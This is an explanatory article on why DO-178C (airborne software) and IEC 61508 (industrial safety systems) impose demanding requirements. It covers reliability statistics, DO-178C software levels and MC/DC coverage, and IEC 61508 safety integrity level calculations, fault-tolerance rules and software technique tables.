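# How consensus committees produced the demanding software requirements of DO-178C and IEC 61508

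## Why software for aircraft and industrial plant needed its own safety standards

DO-178C and IEC 61508 are standards for software whose failure could kill people. DO-178C covers software aboard civil aircraft. IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems in industry, including their software. One such system is the computer that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure climbs too high. Both are consensus standards, which a committee of interested parties agrees on under published rules and which have no legal force of their own. Companies that build the equipment sat on the committees, yet the standards impose costly work on those companies. This makes the standards interesting outside their own industries, to anyone asking whether committees that include regulated companies can write rules that are expensive for those companies to follow.

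People who think consensus committees can write demanding safety rules cite these two cases, lately in arguments about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models and the agents built on them). *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) presents DO-178 as the product of decades of expert consensus and as the kind of measuring instrument AI regulation lacks. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) contrasts both standards with the looser rules for AI. Sceptics credit the demanding requirements to the public authorities behind the committees. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that American safety thresholds came largely from deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts, and that developers should not set their own. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of why people wanted special rules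 for software.

### From relays to programs

For most of the twentieth century, industrial plants relied on simple devices for protection. Vents and relief valves let out excess pressure. Trip systems built from relays, which are electrically operated switches, stopped a process when a reading passed a limit, for instance before a storage tank overflowed. Refineries had used computers to run their processes for years, but doubts about reliability had kept computers out of direct safety roles. By 1995 that reluctance was fading, and computers were taking over emergency shutdown, burner management, and fire and gas detection. Brazendale (1995), writing from within the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, described this change in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*.

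Computers were attractive partly because they could improve safety. They can check critical components far more often than a technician can, and they can monitor the condition of a plant in real time. But Brazendale worried that they are so complex that design errors can go unnoticed, and that they can fail in too many ways for anyone to list.

Aviation went through the change somewhat earlier. Aircraft began to carry software in the 1970s, and by the end of that decade regulators needed guidance that industry accepted for judging whether it was airworthy, according to *Software Specs* by Watrous (2005), then president of the standards body RTCA. The first digital systems mostly did the jobs of the analog equipment they replaced. Cheap computing power then encouraged designers to add functions. The larger systems performed better but also contained more errors, according to Butler and Finelli's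 study from NASA's Langley Research Center, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

### Random and systematic failures

Safety engineers divide failures by cause. A random hardware failure comes from physical wear or chance, such as when a relay contact corrodes or a sensor burns out. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but engineers can work out a failure rate from the records of thousands of relays, then combine the rates of the parts into an estimate for the whole system. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or code, and it recurs whenever the same conditions arise. If a programmer has written the wrong pressure limit into a shutdown system, every copy of that system will fail to shut down the plant in the same emergency.

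Software has only systematic failures. As Butler and Finelli point out, it does not wear out, and its faults are present from the start. A program still appears to fail at random because the inputs that expose its faults arrive unpredictably. It therefore makes sense to speak of a program's failure rate, but that rate is hard to estimate.

The usual engineering remedies for unreliable parts work less well for software. A second copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the first, so it does not protect against them the way a second relay protects against the failure of the first. Separate teams can each write their own version, but experiments reviewed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) showed that such versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so they improve reliability much less than they would if they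 failed independently. Bridge builders can add steel as a safety margin because a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. Software designers have no equivalent, because a program that handles one input correctly may mishandle a nearly identical one.

Many of the mistakes also occur before any code exists. Brazendale reported an HSE analysis of 34 incidents involving control systems, which suggested that most had their root cause in an inadequate specification. Brazendale acknowledged that the sample was too small to be statistically significant, but other studies of software had similar findings. Testing a product against its specification cannot reveal that the specification is wrong.

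### How much testing would be enough

Even if the specification is right, a company might simply want to run the finished software until everyone trusts it. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the most frequently quoted target in the field is the civil airliner requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of suffering such a failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

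If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). That probability is 5% when λ is almost exactly 3/n, so an engineer who sees no failures in n hours can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than that. After a thousand hours without a failure, for example, the strongest claim the engineer can make at that confidence is a rate of at most about three failures per thousand hours.

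To support a claim of one failure per billion hours, n must be 3 billion, or about 340,000 years of continuous running. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 340 years. The total is also some thirty times the hours that Littlewood and Strigini's fleet would fly in its whole life, so even the service record of a successful aircraft type is too short and comes too late. These figures assume that no failures occur. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and if the developers repair the fault, they have a new program, in which the repair may have introduced another fault.

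Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion by a different calculation. They took a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight and calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for one failure. The wait was 1.14 million years with one unit on test and 114 years with 10,000, but budgets rarely allowed more than ten units. They also used data from six experimental programs to examine whether finding and fixing bugs would shorten the wait. Each program improved quickly at first, because the faults that cause the most frequent failures tend to be found first. The remaining faults caused failures so rarely that, on the fitted trend, finding the last one that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

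Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, add conditions that engineers often overlook. The 3/n rule holds only if the testers notice every failure and the inputs in future use have exactly the same distribution as those in the test. Developers may not know what their software depends on. In one assessment, they assured the assessors that their product did not use GPS signals, but it soon stopped working as intended after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

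Testing can still provide useful evidence of reliability. A protection system that acts only in an emergency may need to fail no more than once in a thousand demands. A team could feasibly run 3,000 simulated emergencies, and if none produced a failure, the results would support that claim with 95% confidence. Demonstrating reliability this way becomes impossible only for the strictest requirements, which apply where the consequences of failure are worst. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly for the most critical systems, even though one part of the standard states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

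### Regulating the work as well as the product

Both standards therefore regulate how developers make and check software. Developers still test a great deal, but they must also show that they wrote down what the software should do, reviewed the design and code, controlled every change, and recorded which code implements each requirement and which test checks it. Brazendale summed up the aim as preventing mistakes rather than finding them by testing.

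Reviewing a document does not measure a failure rate, so the evidence falls short of the claim. Ladkin and Littlewood call it an apparent oddity of IEC 61508 that each safety function, such as closing a valve when pressure is too high, has a numerical reliability target, but nobody has to show that the software meets its share. The developer follows recommended methods instead. *Bounding the Black Box* cites the airliner figure as proof that numerical safety thresholds can work for very complex systems, but that requirement, as Littlewood and Strigini quote it, excludes software faults.

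Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer an explanation of how careful work could nonetheless justify confidence. Let p be the probability that the software contains no dangerous fault at all, and let q be the probability that it fails on any one flight if it does contain one. The probability of n flights without a failure is then

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n

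The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of flights, n, grows, but the first does not depend on n. If good development practice makes it 99% likely that the software is free of dangerous faults, then the chance of having no dangerous software failure is at least 99% over any number of flights. The second term matters early on, when a regulator wants some protection in case the software does have a fault. Test flights provide that protection for the first months of service with a few aircraft, and each period without such a failure then supports the next, with a larger fleet.

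The argument's weak point is the value of p, which nobody had measured. The 2014 paper proposed finding out whether plausible values would make the argument work. Littlewood and Strigini had earlier doubted that a development method's track record could provide much evidence. On their simplest model, starting with no prior opinion, a method that has succeeded ten times out of ten has an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding again. That leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure, far above one in a billion. Engineers had good reasons to think that disciplined development reduces faults, but the case for regulating it rests partly on the lack of any practical test that could replace it at the highest levels of criticality.

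### Laws, guidance and standards

Several kinds of document can require a company to work in a certain way, and the consequences of ignoring one matter more than who wrote it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) distinguishes binding regulations, which set essential requirements, from voluntary consensus standards, which supply specific requirements, test methods and industry practice. Between them is a regulator's guidance, which explains how the regulator expects companies to satisfy the law, or which methods it will accept, and usually lets them propose another.

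American law requires aircraft to be airworthy. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, was a consensus standard, and a company that ignored it broke no law. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft in the United States, then issued guidance recognising DO-178B as an acceptable means of compliance, which is a method the FAA accepts for showing that a legal requirement is met. From then on, a company that chose another method had to persuade the FAA that its method was good enough.

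Rules also differ in whether they specify a method. A goal-setting rule states only the required result, such as that a pressure vessel must not burst in normal use, while a prescriptive rule states how to achieve it, such as by making the walls from steel of a given thickness. Inspectors can check compliance with a prescriptive rule quickly, but the rule may become outdated as technology changes. A goal-setting rule allows new designs, but leads to argument over whether each one achieves the goal.

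DO-178C mainly sets objectives that the developer must show have been met, and leaves most of the choice of method to the developer. The objectives concern the development work, such as having tests that cover every requirement, rather than the number of accidents. IEC 61508 is more prescriptive. In the 1995 draft that Brazendale described, tables ranked techniques according to how reliable the safety function had to be, and a designer who preferred a technique outside the tables had to justify it in detail.

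The same draft did not state how safe a plant should be, because its drafters considered that a legal matter outside the standard's scope. The sceptics are therefore partly right, since society was to decide through its laws how much risk to accept. But the committee decided what work a given degree of safety required, and much of the cost to companies lies in that work. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) says this decision is missing for frontier AI, so developers must decide for themselves how much assurance is enough. Assurance means both justified confidence that a system is safe enough and the work that produces the evidence for it.

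### The organisations and the editions

RTCA is an American non-profit that develops technical guidance for aviation through committees whose meetings are open to anyone interested. Its counterpart, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment (EUROCAE), publishes DO-178C as ED-12C. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) produces worldwide electrical standards through national committees, which receive drafts for comment (Ladkin, 2022, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*).

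The main editions are these:

- 1982: DO-178
- 1985: DO-178A
- 1992: DO-178B
- 1998–2000: IEC 61508, first edition, with the software part in 1998
- 2010: IEC 61508, second edition, which The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists as the current one
- 2011: DO-178C, approved in December and on sale from January 2012
- Forthcoming: IEC 61508, third edition. Voting on the software part closed on 13 November 2026, according to the catalogue entry for IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027.

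## What DO-178C requires and how structural coverage is measured

Before anyone applies DO-178C, safety engineers assess the aircraft as a whole. They work out how each function could fail, such as a display showing the wrong airspeed, and classify each failure by its worst effect on the aircraft and the people aboard. Each piece of software is assigned a level, from A to E, based on the worst failure it could contribute to. The level determines which of DO-178C's objectives the developer must show have been met. Some objectives also require independence, meaning that someone other than the author does the checking.

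| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives requiring independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants, or a crew too overloaded to fly reliably | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins or a much heavier crew workload, possibly injuries | 62 | 5 |
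| D | Minor: slightly smaller margins, or some discomfort for passengers | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

### What the software team takes from the safety engineers

DO-178C does not cover the hazard assessment, which falls under a separate industry guideline, ARP4754A. Ansys, a vendor of engineering software, lists ARP4754B as the newer edition. The safety engineers also supply requirements that the software must meet. In a 2012 NASA paper, *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, Holloway explains why DO-178C can leave so much to others. If the requirements already include everything needed for safety, software that meets them is safe enough, and the developers need only show that they have implemented the requirements correctly.

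This reasoning depends on developers receiving good requirements and the right software level. Holloway and Graydon (2018), who reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C for the FAA in *Explicate ’78*, warn that developers may correctly implement bad requirements. If software that could cause a crash is assigned Level D, critical errors are more likely to remain in it, while assigning Level A to harmless software makes the developer spend money unnecessarily.

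Developers often have to write requirements for behaviour that the system requirements do not mention, such as how often the program reads a sensor. DO-178C calls these derived requirements. Developers must justify each one and pass it to the safety engineers, who check whether it affects their assessment.

### What changes from level to level

The objectives cover planning, development, verification, configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the certification authority, the public body that approves aircraft. At Level A, 43 of the 71 objectives concern verification, which means checking the products of development by review, analysis and testing.

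The requirements increase most between Levels D and C. At Level D, developers show that their high-level requirements reflect what the system needs and that the finished program meets them, but no objective requires anyone to review the source code. From Level C upwards, they must also write low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to program from, and check the design and code against them. Level B adds seven objectives, mostly on whether the requirements and design suit the aircraft's computer and can be verified. Level A adds only two, but requires independence for twelve more objectives than Level B does.

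The totals in the table are the ones usually quoted, and they match the DO-178B totals once the revision's changes are included. In *DO-178C*, Brosgol and Comar (2010) list 66, 65, 57 and 28 objectives for Levels A to D of DO-178B. The revision added two objectives about parameter data files, which hold settings that engineers can change without altering the program, and one of these applies at Level D. It also added two quality assurance objectives at Levels A and B and three at Level C. Level A gained one objective about machine code that has no counterpart in the source code, and Level D lost three about low-level requirements and source code. These changes bring the totals to 71, 69, 62 and 26. The same calculation gives 30, 18, 5 and 2 objectives that must be met with independence. Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools, publishes independence figures that are three higher at every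 level, a difference that the changes between editions do not explain.

At Levels C and D, independence applies only to quality assurance, whose staff check that developers follow their own plans and must have the authority to get problems corrected. Level B also requires it for 13 verification objectives, including the check that the code complies with the low-level requirements. The checker can be a close colleague. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a paper from another tool vendor, reports that DO-178C's companion document does not require a separate company or reporting line. Where independence applies, whoever writes the tests of the low-level requirements must not have written the code, so that one person's misreading does not end up in both. Programmers may still write tests of the high-level requirements. Independence therefore guards better against one person's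 misunderstanding than against pressure from an employer.

DO-178C gives few reasons for its requirements. Holloway and Graydon found that in many cases neither DO-178C nor its companion document explains why a given set of objectives is enough for a given level. They report that the committee broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed little on why, and even less on why objectives were assigned to particular levels.

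### Evidence and traceability

The applicant, the company seeking the authority's approval, supports its claims with records. DO-178C describes 22 kinds, including plans, requirements, source code, test results and problem reports. Early in the project, the applicant writes a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification to tell the authority how it intends to meet the objectives. At the end, it submits a Software Accomplishment Summary to report what it did and justify leaving any known problem unfixed.

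Traceability links these records. Suppose an aircraft must sound a warning if the landing gear is up and the aircraft is low, or if the pilot presses a test button. Developers record which high-level requirement contains this rule, which low-level requirements refine it, and which lines of code implement them. They also link each requirement to its test cases, each test case to the procedure that runs it, and each procedure to its results. The links must work in both directions, so that a reviewer can check that every requirement was implemented and tested, and that every line of code traces back to a requirement. Code that no requirement calls for might do something unexpected in flight.

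The records are useful only if everyone knows which versions belong together. Configuration management requires developers to label every version, control changes, track problems until they are resolved, and ensure that only authorised versions reach the aircraft. Developers must also control the tools they use to build the program, because a different version of a compiler (the tool that translates source code into machine code) can produce slightly different machine code from the same source. The same six configuration management objectives apply at every level from A to D, although developers may control some records less strictly at the lower levels.

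Tools raise a further problem when they take over work that people would otherwise do. Tool qualification is the process of showing that relying on a tool gives at least as much confidence as the work it replaces. How much evidence this takes depends on the software level and on the harm that a faulty tool could do. AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?*, from a vendor of compilers and verification tools, describes three cases:

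- A tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software could insert an error.
- A checking tool could miss an error, and developers might also use its results to justify skipping other work. For example, a tool might report that no routine in a program calls itself, and the developers might then remove the checks that stop the program from running out of memory for nested calls.
- A checking tool could miss an error, without its results justifying any other omission.

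There are five tool qualification levels. The top four require roughly the same work as software Levels A to D, so a code generator for Level A software must be developed about as carefully as the software itself.

Holloway and Graydon found that although every record under DO-178C should be complete, consistent and unambiguous, no objective requires developers to show that their requirements are complete. Differences in how much proof assessors demand may explain some of the variation applicants report in the effort needed to win approval.

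### Testing against requirements

DO-178C requires testers to derive their tests from the requirements. For the landing-gear warning, they would check that it sounds when the gear is up and the aircraft is low, and that it stays silent when the gear is down. They would also write robustness tests, which check the response to abnormal inputs such as an impossible altitude. These tests must also come from requirements, so someone has to specify what the software should do when a sensor sends invalid data. Some of the tests must run on the type of computer used in the aircraft.

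Two analyses then show whether the tests were thorough. Level D requires only the first, which checks that every requirement has adequate tests. From Level C upwards, developers must also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program's code the requirements-based tests exercised. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) says this measure is relied on partly because there is no objective way to measure software quality by testing.

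### Three measures of coverage

The code for the landing-gear warning might sound the warning if (A and B) or C is true, where A means the gear is up, B means the aircraft is low, and C means the pilot is pressing the test button. Each of these is a condition, a simple statement that is true or false. The whole expression "(A and B) or C" is a decision. A test can be written as three letters, so TTF means that A and B are true and C is false.

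Level C requires statement coverage, which means that the tests must run every statement in the program at least once. The single test TTF achieves this, because it makes the decision true and the program then sounds the warning. It does not check that the warning stays silent when the decision is false.

Level B adds decision coverage. The tests must make every decision come out both true and false at least once, and they must use every entry and exit point in the program. Adding FTF, which makes the decision false, is enough here. But only A differs between the two tests, so a faulty program that checked the gear and ignored the altitude and the button would pass.

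Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Each condition must take both values, and the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Four of the eight possible combinations are sufficient:

| Test | A: gear up | B: aircraft low | C: button pressed | Does the warning sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Yes |
| FTF | False | True | False | No |
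| TFF | True | False | False | No |
| TFT | True | False | True | Yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in A but give different outcomes, which shows that A affects the outcome. TTF and TFF show the same for B, as do TFF and TFT for C.

A decision with n conditions has 2^n combinations of values, and showing the effect of each condition in this way takes at least n + 1 tests. This minimum can be proved by drawing each test as a dot and joining the two tests in each pair with a line. There are n lines, each changing a different condition and no other. The lines cannot form a closed loop, because going round a loop would return every condition to its starting value, and a condition that changes on only one line cannot change back. Without a loop, n lines need at least n + 1 dots.

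The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC requires a minimum of only 11 tests. According to Holloway, the committee behind DO-178B adopted MC/DC as a compromise, because it wanted tests to explore all the logic of Level A software but considered trying every combination impractical. MC/DC can therefore miss some errors. A program with its brackets in the wrong place, computing "A and (B or C)", would pass all four tests above, even though its test button would work only with the gear up.

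### What a gap in coverage means

In structural coverage analysis, developers run the tests they have written from the requirements, record which code the tests exercised, and look for gaps. If the tests already cover the code to the extent the level requires, developers don't have to write more. Holloway insists that this analysis is not a form of testing, although people often speak of "MC/DC testing".

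Suppose that the analysis finds a few lines that silence the warning during maintenance, and that no test ever ran them. Brosgol and Comar list four possible explanations, each with its own remedy:

- The requirements never mentioned maintenance. Developers add the missing requirement.
- The requirement exists, but nobody tested it. Testers add a test.
- The lines are dead code, which serves no purpose. Developers remove them.
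- The lines are deactivated code, which developers included on purpose but which this aircraft does not use. Developers show that it cannot run.

A tester could close the gap faster by reading the code and choosing inputs to run the missed lines, but this would hide the problem that the analysis had found. DO-178C therefore states explicitly that only requirements-based tests count towards structural coverage (Pothon, 2012, *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*). The analysis can reveal missing tests, as well as requirements that exist only in the code, but not a requirement that everyone overlooked, because no code was written for it.

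From Level C upwards, developers must also show that the tests exercised the ways components of the program exchange data and control one another. At Level A, they must separately verify any machine instructions the compiler inserts that do not correspond directly to anything in the source, because complete coverage of the source would not show that those instructions are correct. DO-178C does not specify what kind of verification this requires.

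### How DO-178C changed the definition of MC/DC

The definition in DO-178B required testers to vary one condition while holding all the others fixed, as in the three pairs above. DO-178C also lets other conditions vary if they cannot affect the outcome. Engineers call this version "masking MC/DC". Under it, FTF and TFT can show that C matters, although all three conditions change between them. "A and B" is false in both tests, so only C can have changed the result.

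The wider definition helps most when the same condition appears twice, as in "(A and B) or (not A and C)". Each appearance of A counts as a separate condition, but one cannot change without the other, so MC/DC is impossible under the strict definition. The revision made an existing practice official. Pothon notes that authorities had already accepted masking under DO-178B, and ten years before the revision the tutorial by Hayhurst and colleagues had reprinted a position paper on it from the certification authorities' software team.

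### How much of the method DO-178C fixes

Critics often call DO-178C prescriptive. In 2005, as the revision began, Holloway wrote to the committee that DO-178B was mostly a prescriptive standard. But in his 2012 paper he stresses how much freedom developers have, and suggests that this may surprise people who know the document only through academic criticism. The two descriptions fit different parts of the document.

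Developers choose their own programming language, design method, tools, order of work and record format. Many objectives also don't specify a method. To show that source code is accurate and consistent, for instance, a developer might combine manual review with automated analysis. DO-178C describes activities for meeting each objective, but an applicant may use others if the authority approves.

In practice, the listed activities are the default. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, tells them to check that an applicant's plans include all the activities, and to look for a documented request for approval of any departure.

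DO-178C is most prescriptive about evidence. It specifies two tiers of requirements from Level C upwards, tests derived from those requirements, and a particular measure of coverage for each level from A to C. Because achieving MC/DC is itself the objective, a company that thinks it has a better measure must propose it as an alternative method and justify it to the authority. It can do so with an assurance case, a structured argument that links evidence to safety claims, but the FAA guide warns its engineers that they will generally need specialists to help evaluate one. A supplement to DO-178C makes the process easier for formal methods, which use mathematical proof to verify software, by setting out how proofs can replace some requirements-based tests.

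## What IEC 61508 requires and how safety integrity levels are set

DO-178C starts from the results of a hazard assessment, while IEC 61508 also covers the assessment itself and sets requirements that continue until the owner dismantles the equipment. IEC 61508 has seven parts. The first four contain the general, hardware and software requirements and the definitions. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains that these four are binding on anyone who claims to comply. The other three offer guidance and example methods, which engineers may replace with suitable alternatives.

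Suppose a plant has a vessel that separates gas from liquid. If the outlet pipe blocks, the pressure rises until the vessel bursts. The owner is considering a safety function that closes the inlet valve when the pressure passes a limit. It would need a pressure sensor, a small computer and the valve.

### The safety lifecycle

IEC 61508 arranges its requirements along a safety lifecycle of 16 phases:

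- Phases 1 to 5: engineers define the equipment, analyse its hazards, and decide which safety functions it needs and how reliable each must be.
- Phases 6 to 8: they plan operation, validation and installation.
- Phases 9 to 11: they specify and build the safety systems, along with other protection such as relief valves.
- Phases 12 and 13: they install everything and check that it works together.
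- Phases 14 to 16: the owner operates, maintains, modifies and finally dismantles the equipment.

The 34 incidents that Brazendale reported help explain this breadth. Fifteen had their primary cause in specification and seven in changes made after the system entered service. Only five came from design and implementation, so a standard for designers and programmers alone would have missed most of the causes.

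### From a hazard to an allowed failure probability

The hazard analysis treats the vessel as if it had no safety system. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a common method, specialists go through the plant drawings section by section. They combine a property such as pressure or flow with a guide word such as "more", "less" or "reverse", then ask what could cause that deviation and what would follow. For the vessel, they consider "more pressure" and identify a blocked outlet as a cause. They estimate that the outlet will block once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. Each blockage is a demand on the safety function.

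They then need a tolerable frequency for the vessel bursting. The standard does not supply one, so owners take it from law, regulators or company policy. According to Lundteigen, the offshore oil and gas industry often tolerates the loss of a main safety feature, such as the escape routes, no more than once in 10,000 years, and often sets a limit ten times stricter for each event that could cause such a loss. The standard's first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), also does not specify which level a particular safety function needs or how engineers should work it out.

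Suppose the owner of the vessel settles on once in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 times a year. The vessel bursts only if the outlet blocks and the safety function fails, so

allowed failure probability = tolerable frequency ÷ demand frequency = 0.0001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.002

The function may fail at most once in 500 demands. Engineers also express this as a risk reduction factor of 500.

The answer depends heavily on decisions made outside the standard. If the owner chose a limit ten times stricter, the allowed probability would fall to 0.0002. If the owner instead fitted a mechanical relief valve that fails one time in ten, independently of the electronics, the allowed probability for the electronic function would rise to 0.02.

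### The two SIL tables

A safety integrity level, or SIL, corresponds to a range of failure probabilities or failure rates. IEC 61508 has one table for functions that act less than once a year on average and another for functions that act more often or run continuously. The two are combined here:

| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
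|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |

The vessel's allowed probability of 0.002 falls in SIL 2. The stricter limit would have raised the requirement to SIL 3, and the relief valve would have lowered it to SIL 1.

The hourly figures measure something different from the others, so they are not as much stricter as they look. A railway signalling system works all the time, so a dangerous failure can cause an accident at any moment, not only in a rare emergency. In the 1995 draft that Brazendale described, the second column had the same figures as the first, expressed as failures per year. A year has 8,760 hours, so dividing the yearly figures by 10,000 gives roughly the same requirement per hour.

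A SIL belongs to a safety function and not to a piece of equipment. A manufacturer that advertises a "SIL 2 sensor" means one suitable for use in SIL 2 functions. (Carmakers use a separate scale, from A to D.)

Engineers who already have the figure of 0.002 still need the SIL because, as Lundteigen explains, a probability is little help in choosing a programming language or deciding how thoroughly to document a design. The SIL determines how strict the requirements on such matters are.

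### Calculating the hardware's failure probability

Before designing the function, engineers write a safety requirements specification. For the vessel, it would state the pressure at which the valve must close, how quickly it must close, what should happen if the power fails, and how staff can test the function or temporarily override it.

They then estimate how often the hardware will fail. The failures that matter most are dangerous ones that nobody notices, such as a valve that has stuck open. Because the function hardly ever acts, such a fault stays hidden until the next test or the next emergency. Let λ be the rate of these failures per hour and T the number of hours between tests. If λT is small, the probability that the function has already failed t hours after a test is about λt. This grows steadily from zero to λT, so its average is

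probability of failure on demand ≈ λT ÷ 2

Suppose the sensor, computer and valve together have an undetected dangerous failure rate of 10^-6 per hour, every test finds all existing faults, and staff repair them immediately.

| Time between tests | T in hours | Average failure probability | Meets the target of 0.002? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,760 | 0.0044 | No |
| Three months | 2,190 | 0.0011 | Yes |

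With yearly tests, the vessel would burst about once in 4,600 years on average, more than twice as often as the owner will tolerate. Quarterly tests reduce this to about once in 18,000 years. Both results are within the SIL 2 range, so a design can be in the right range and still miss the target from the hazard analysis.

The owner could also add a second channel, so that either of two complete sets of equipment can shut off the flow, and test both yearly. If the channels failed independently, the average probability of both being out of action would be (λT)² ÷ 3, or about 0.000026. But if one dangerous failure in ten affects both channels, perhaps because moisture gets into both sensors, these shared failures alone contribute about 0.00044. That is 17 times the figure for independent failures, though it still meets the target.

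### Fault-tolerance rules and limits on claims

Calculations like these depend on failure rates, and a manufacturer or designer may choose optimistic ones. Brazendale warned of a great danger in "the numbers game". IEC 61508 therefore also requires a minimum hardware fault tolerance, which is the number of dangerous faults a part of the system can have and still work. Three sensors that trigger a shutdown when any two agree have a fault tolerance of one.

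The minimum depends on the SIL, on how well engineers understand the device, and on its safe failure fraction. This is the share of its failures that either lead to a safe state or are dangerous but quickly detected. For complex devices, such as those containing a microprocessor, the highest permitted SILs are:

| Safe failure fraction | Tolerates no faults | Tolerates one fault | Tolerates two faults |
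|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| Above 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

Simple devices with well-known failures, such as most valves, generally qualify for one level higher. Lundteigen works through a SIL 2 function much like the one on the vessel. One computer is enough because its safe failure fraction is 95%. One valve is also enough at 62%, because it is a simple device. But the sensor is complex and reaches only 85%, so the designer must add a second one. The same rule would require a second sensor on the vessel, even though the function passed the calculation with one.

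Designers can avoid this rule if they have extensive records of the device in use. A single sensor is then acceptable for a SIL 2 function that rarely acts, but the calculation must allow for uncertainty in the failure rate. The standard does not specify how much experience is enough. Exida, a certification company, suggests 30 million hours across at least ten applications, which would take 1,000 devices about 3.4 years. A hardware or software upgrade may invalidate the records.

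IEC 61508 also bars anyone from claiming a failure probability below 10^-5 per demand or a failure rate below 10^-9 per hour for a single safety system, whatever the calculated result. These are the lowest values in the SIL tables. IEC describes them as what relatively complex systems can achieve at present, and accepts that simpler ones may do better. Adding channels within the system does not remove the limit, so an owner who needs more protection has to add a separate system. Under the 1995 draft, engineers could combine the credit for two electronic systems only if these used different technologies and measurements, had separate maintenance procedures, and shared no parts whose failure could disable both. Otherwise, they had to show by analysis that shared failures were very unlikely.

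Some industries consider even SIL 4 unrealistic and exclude it, although many railway signalling functions meet it.

The 1995 draft also did not allow engineers to assume that an ordinary control system would create a dangerous demand less often than once in ten years, unless its developers had followed the standard. If a control fault, rather than a blockage, closed the vessel's outlet, engineers would have to assume at least 0.1 demands a year. The allowed failure probability would then fall to 0.001, on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

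### Tables of software techniques

The failure rates and fault-tolerance rules do not show whether the program in the vessel's computer is correct. For that, developers write a specification for the software, then design it, divide it into modules, code them and test them, first separately and then together. At each stage they check the result against the stage before. Much of this resembles DO-178C, but IEC 61508 also has tables that grade particular techniques by SIL. This one, from the 1995 draft, covers software design and development:

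| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal methods | – | R | R | HR |
| Semi-formal methods, such as logic diagrams | R | HR | HR | HR |
| A structured design method | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Dividing the program into modules | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Design and coding standards | R | HR | HR | HR |

HR means "highly recommended", and developers who leave out such a technique must explain why. R means "recommended", and Lundteigen says that developers may replace such a technique with one of similar capability without giving a reason. A dash means the standard makes no recommendation. Some tables also mark techniques as "not recommended", and developers who use one must justify it. For example, the 2010 edition marks the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults as "not recommended" above SIL 1.

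The 2010 edition highly recommends strongly typed programming languages at every SIL, because the compiler can catch errors such as text supplied where the program needs a number. It highly recommends automated checks on error-prone language features only at SIL 3 and SIL 4. Other requirements apply at every SIL but become more demanding at higher levels. In the hardware part, for example, developers must always document each step, but the required effectiveness of that documentation is low at SIL 1 and SIL 2, medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4.

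The tables are in a binding annex, and they remain there in the draft of the third edition's software part that IEC circulated for voting in 2025.

Plant owners rarely work through these tables, because they usually buy a controller that a certification company has already assessed. The manufacturer provides a safety manual with rules for programming it. In Lundteigen's example, the manual for a controller made by ABB, an industrial equipment company, forbids loops in safety programs written in one text-based language. It permits another language, which represents a program as a sequence of steps, only up to SIL 2. ABB's programming software can block a program that breaks certain rules from loading.

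### Who assesses the work

IEC 61508 requires a functional safety assessment, in which people independent of the project judge whether it has met the requirements. For the design and construction of the safety system, including its software, the minimum independence rises with the SIL:

- SIL 1: an independent person
- SIL 2: an independent person or an independent department
- SIL 3: an independent department or an independent organisation
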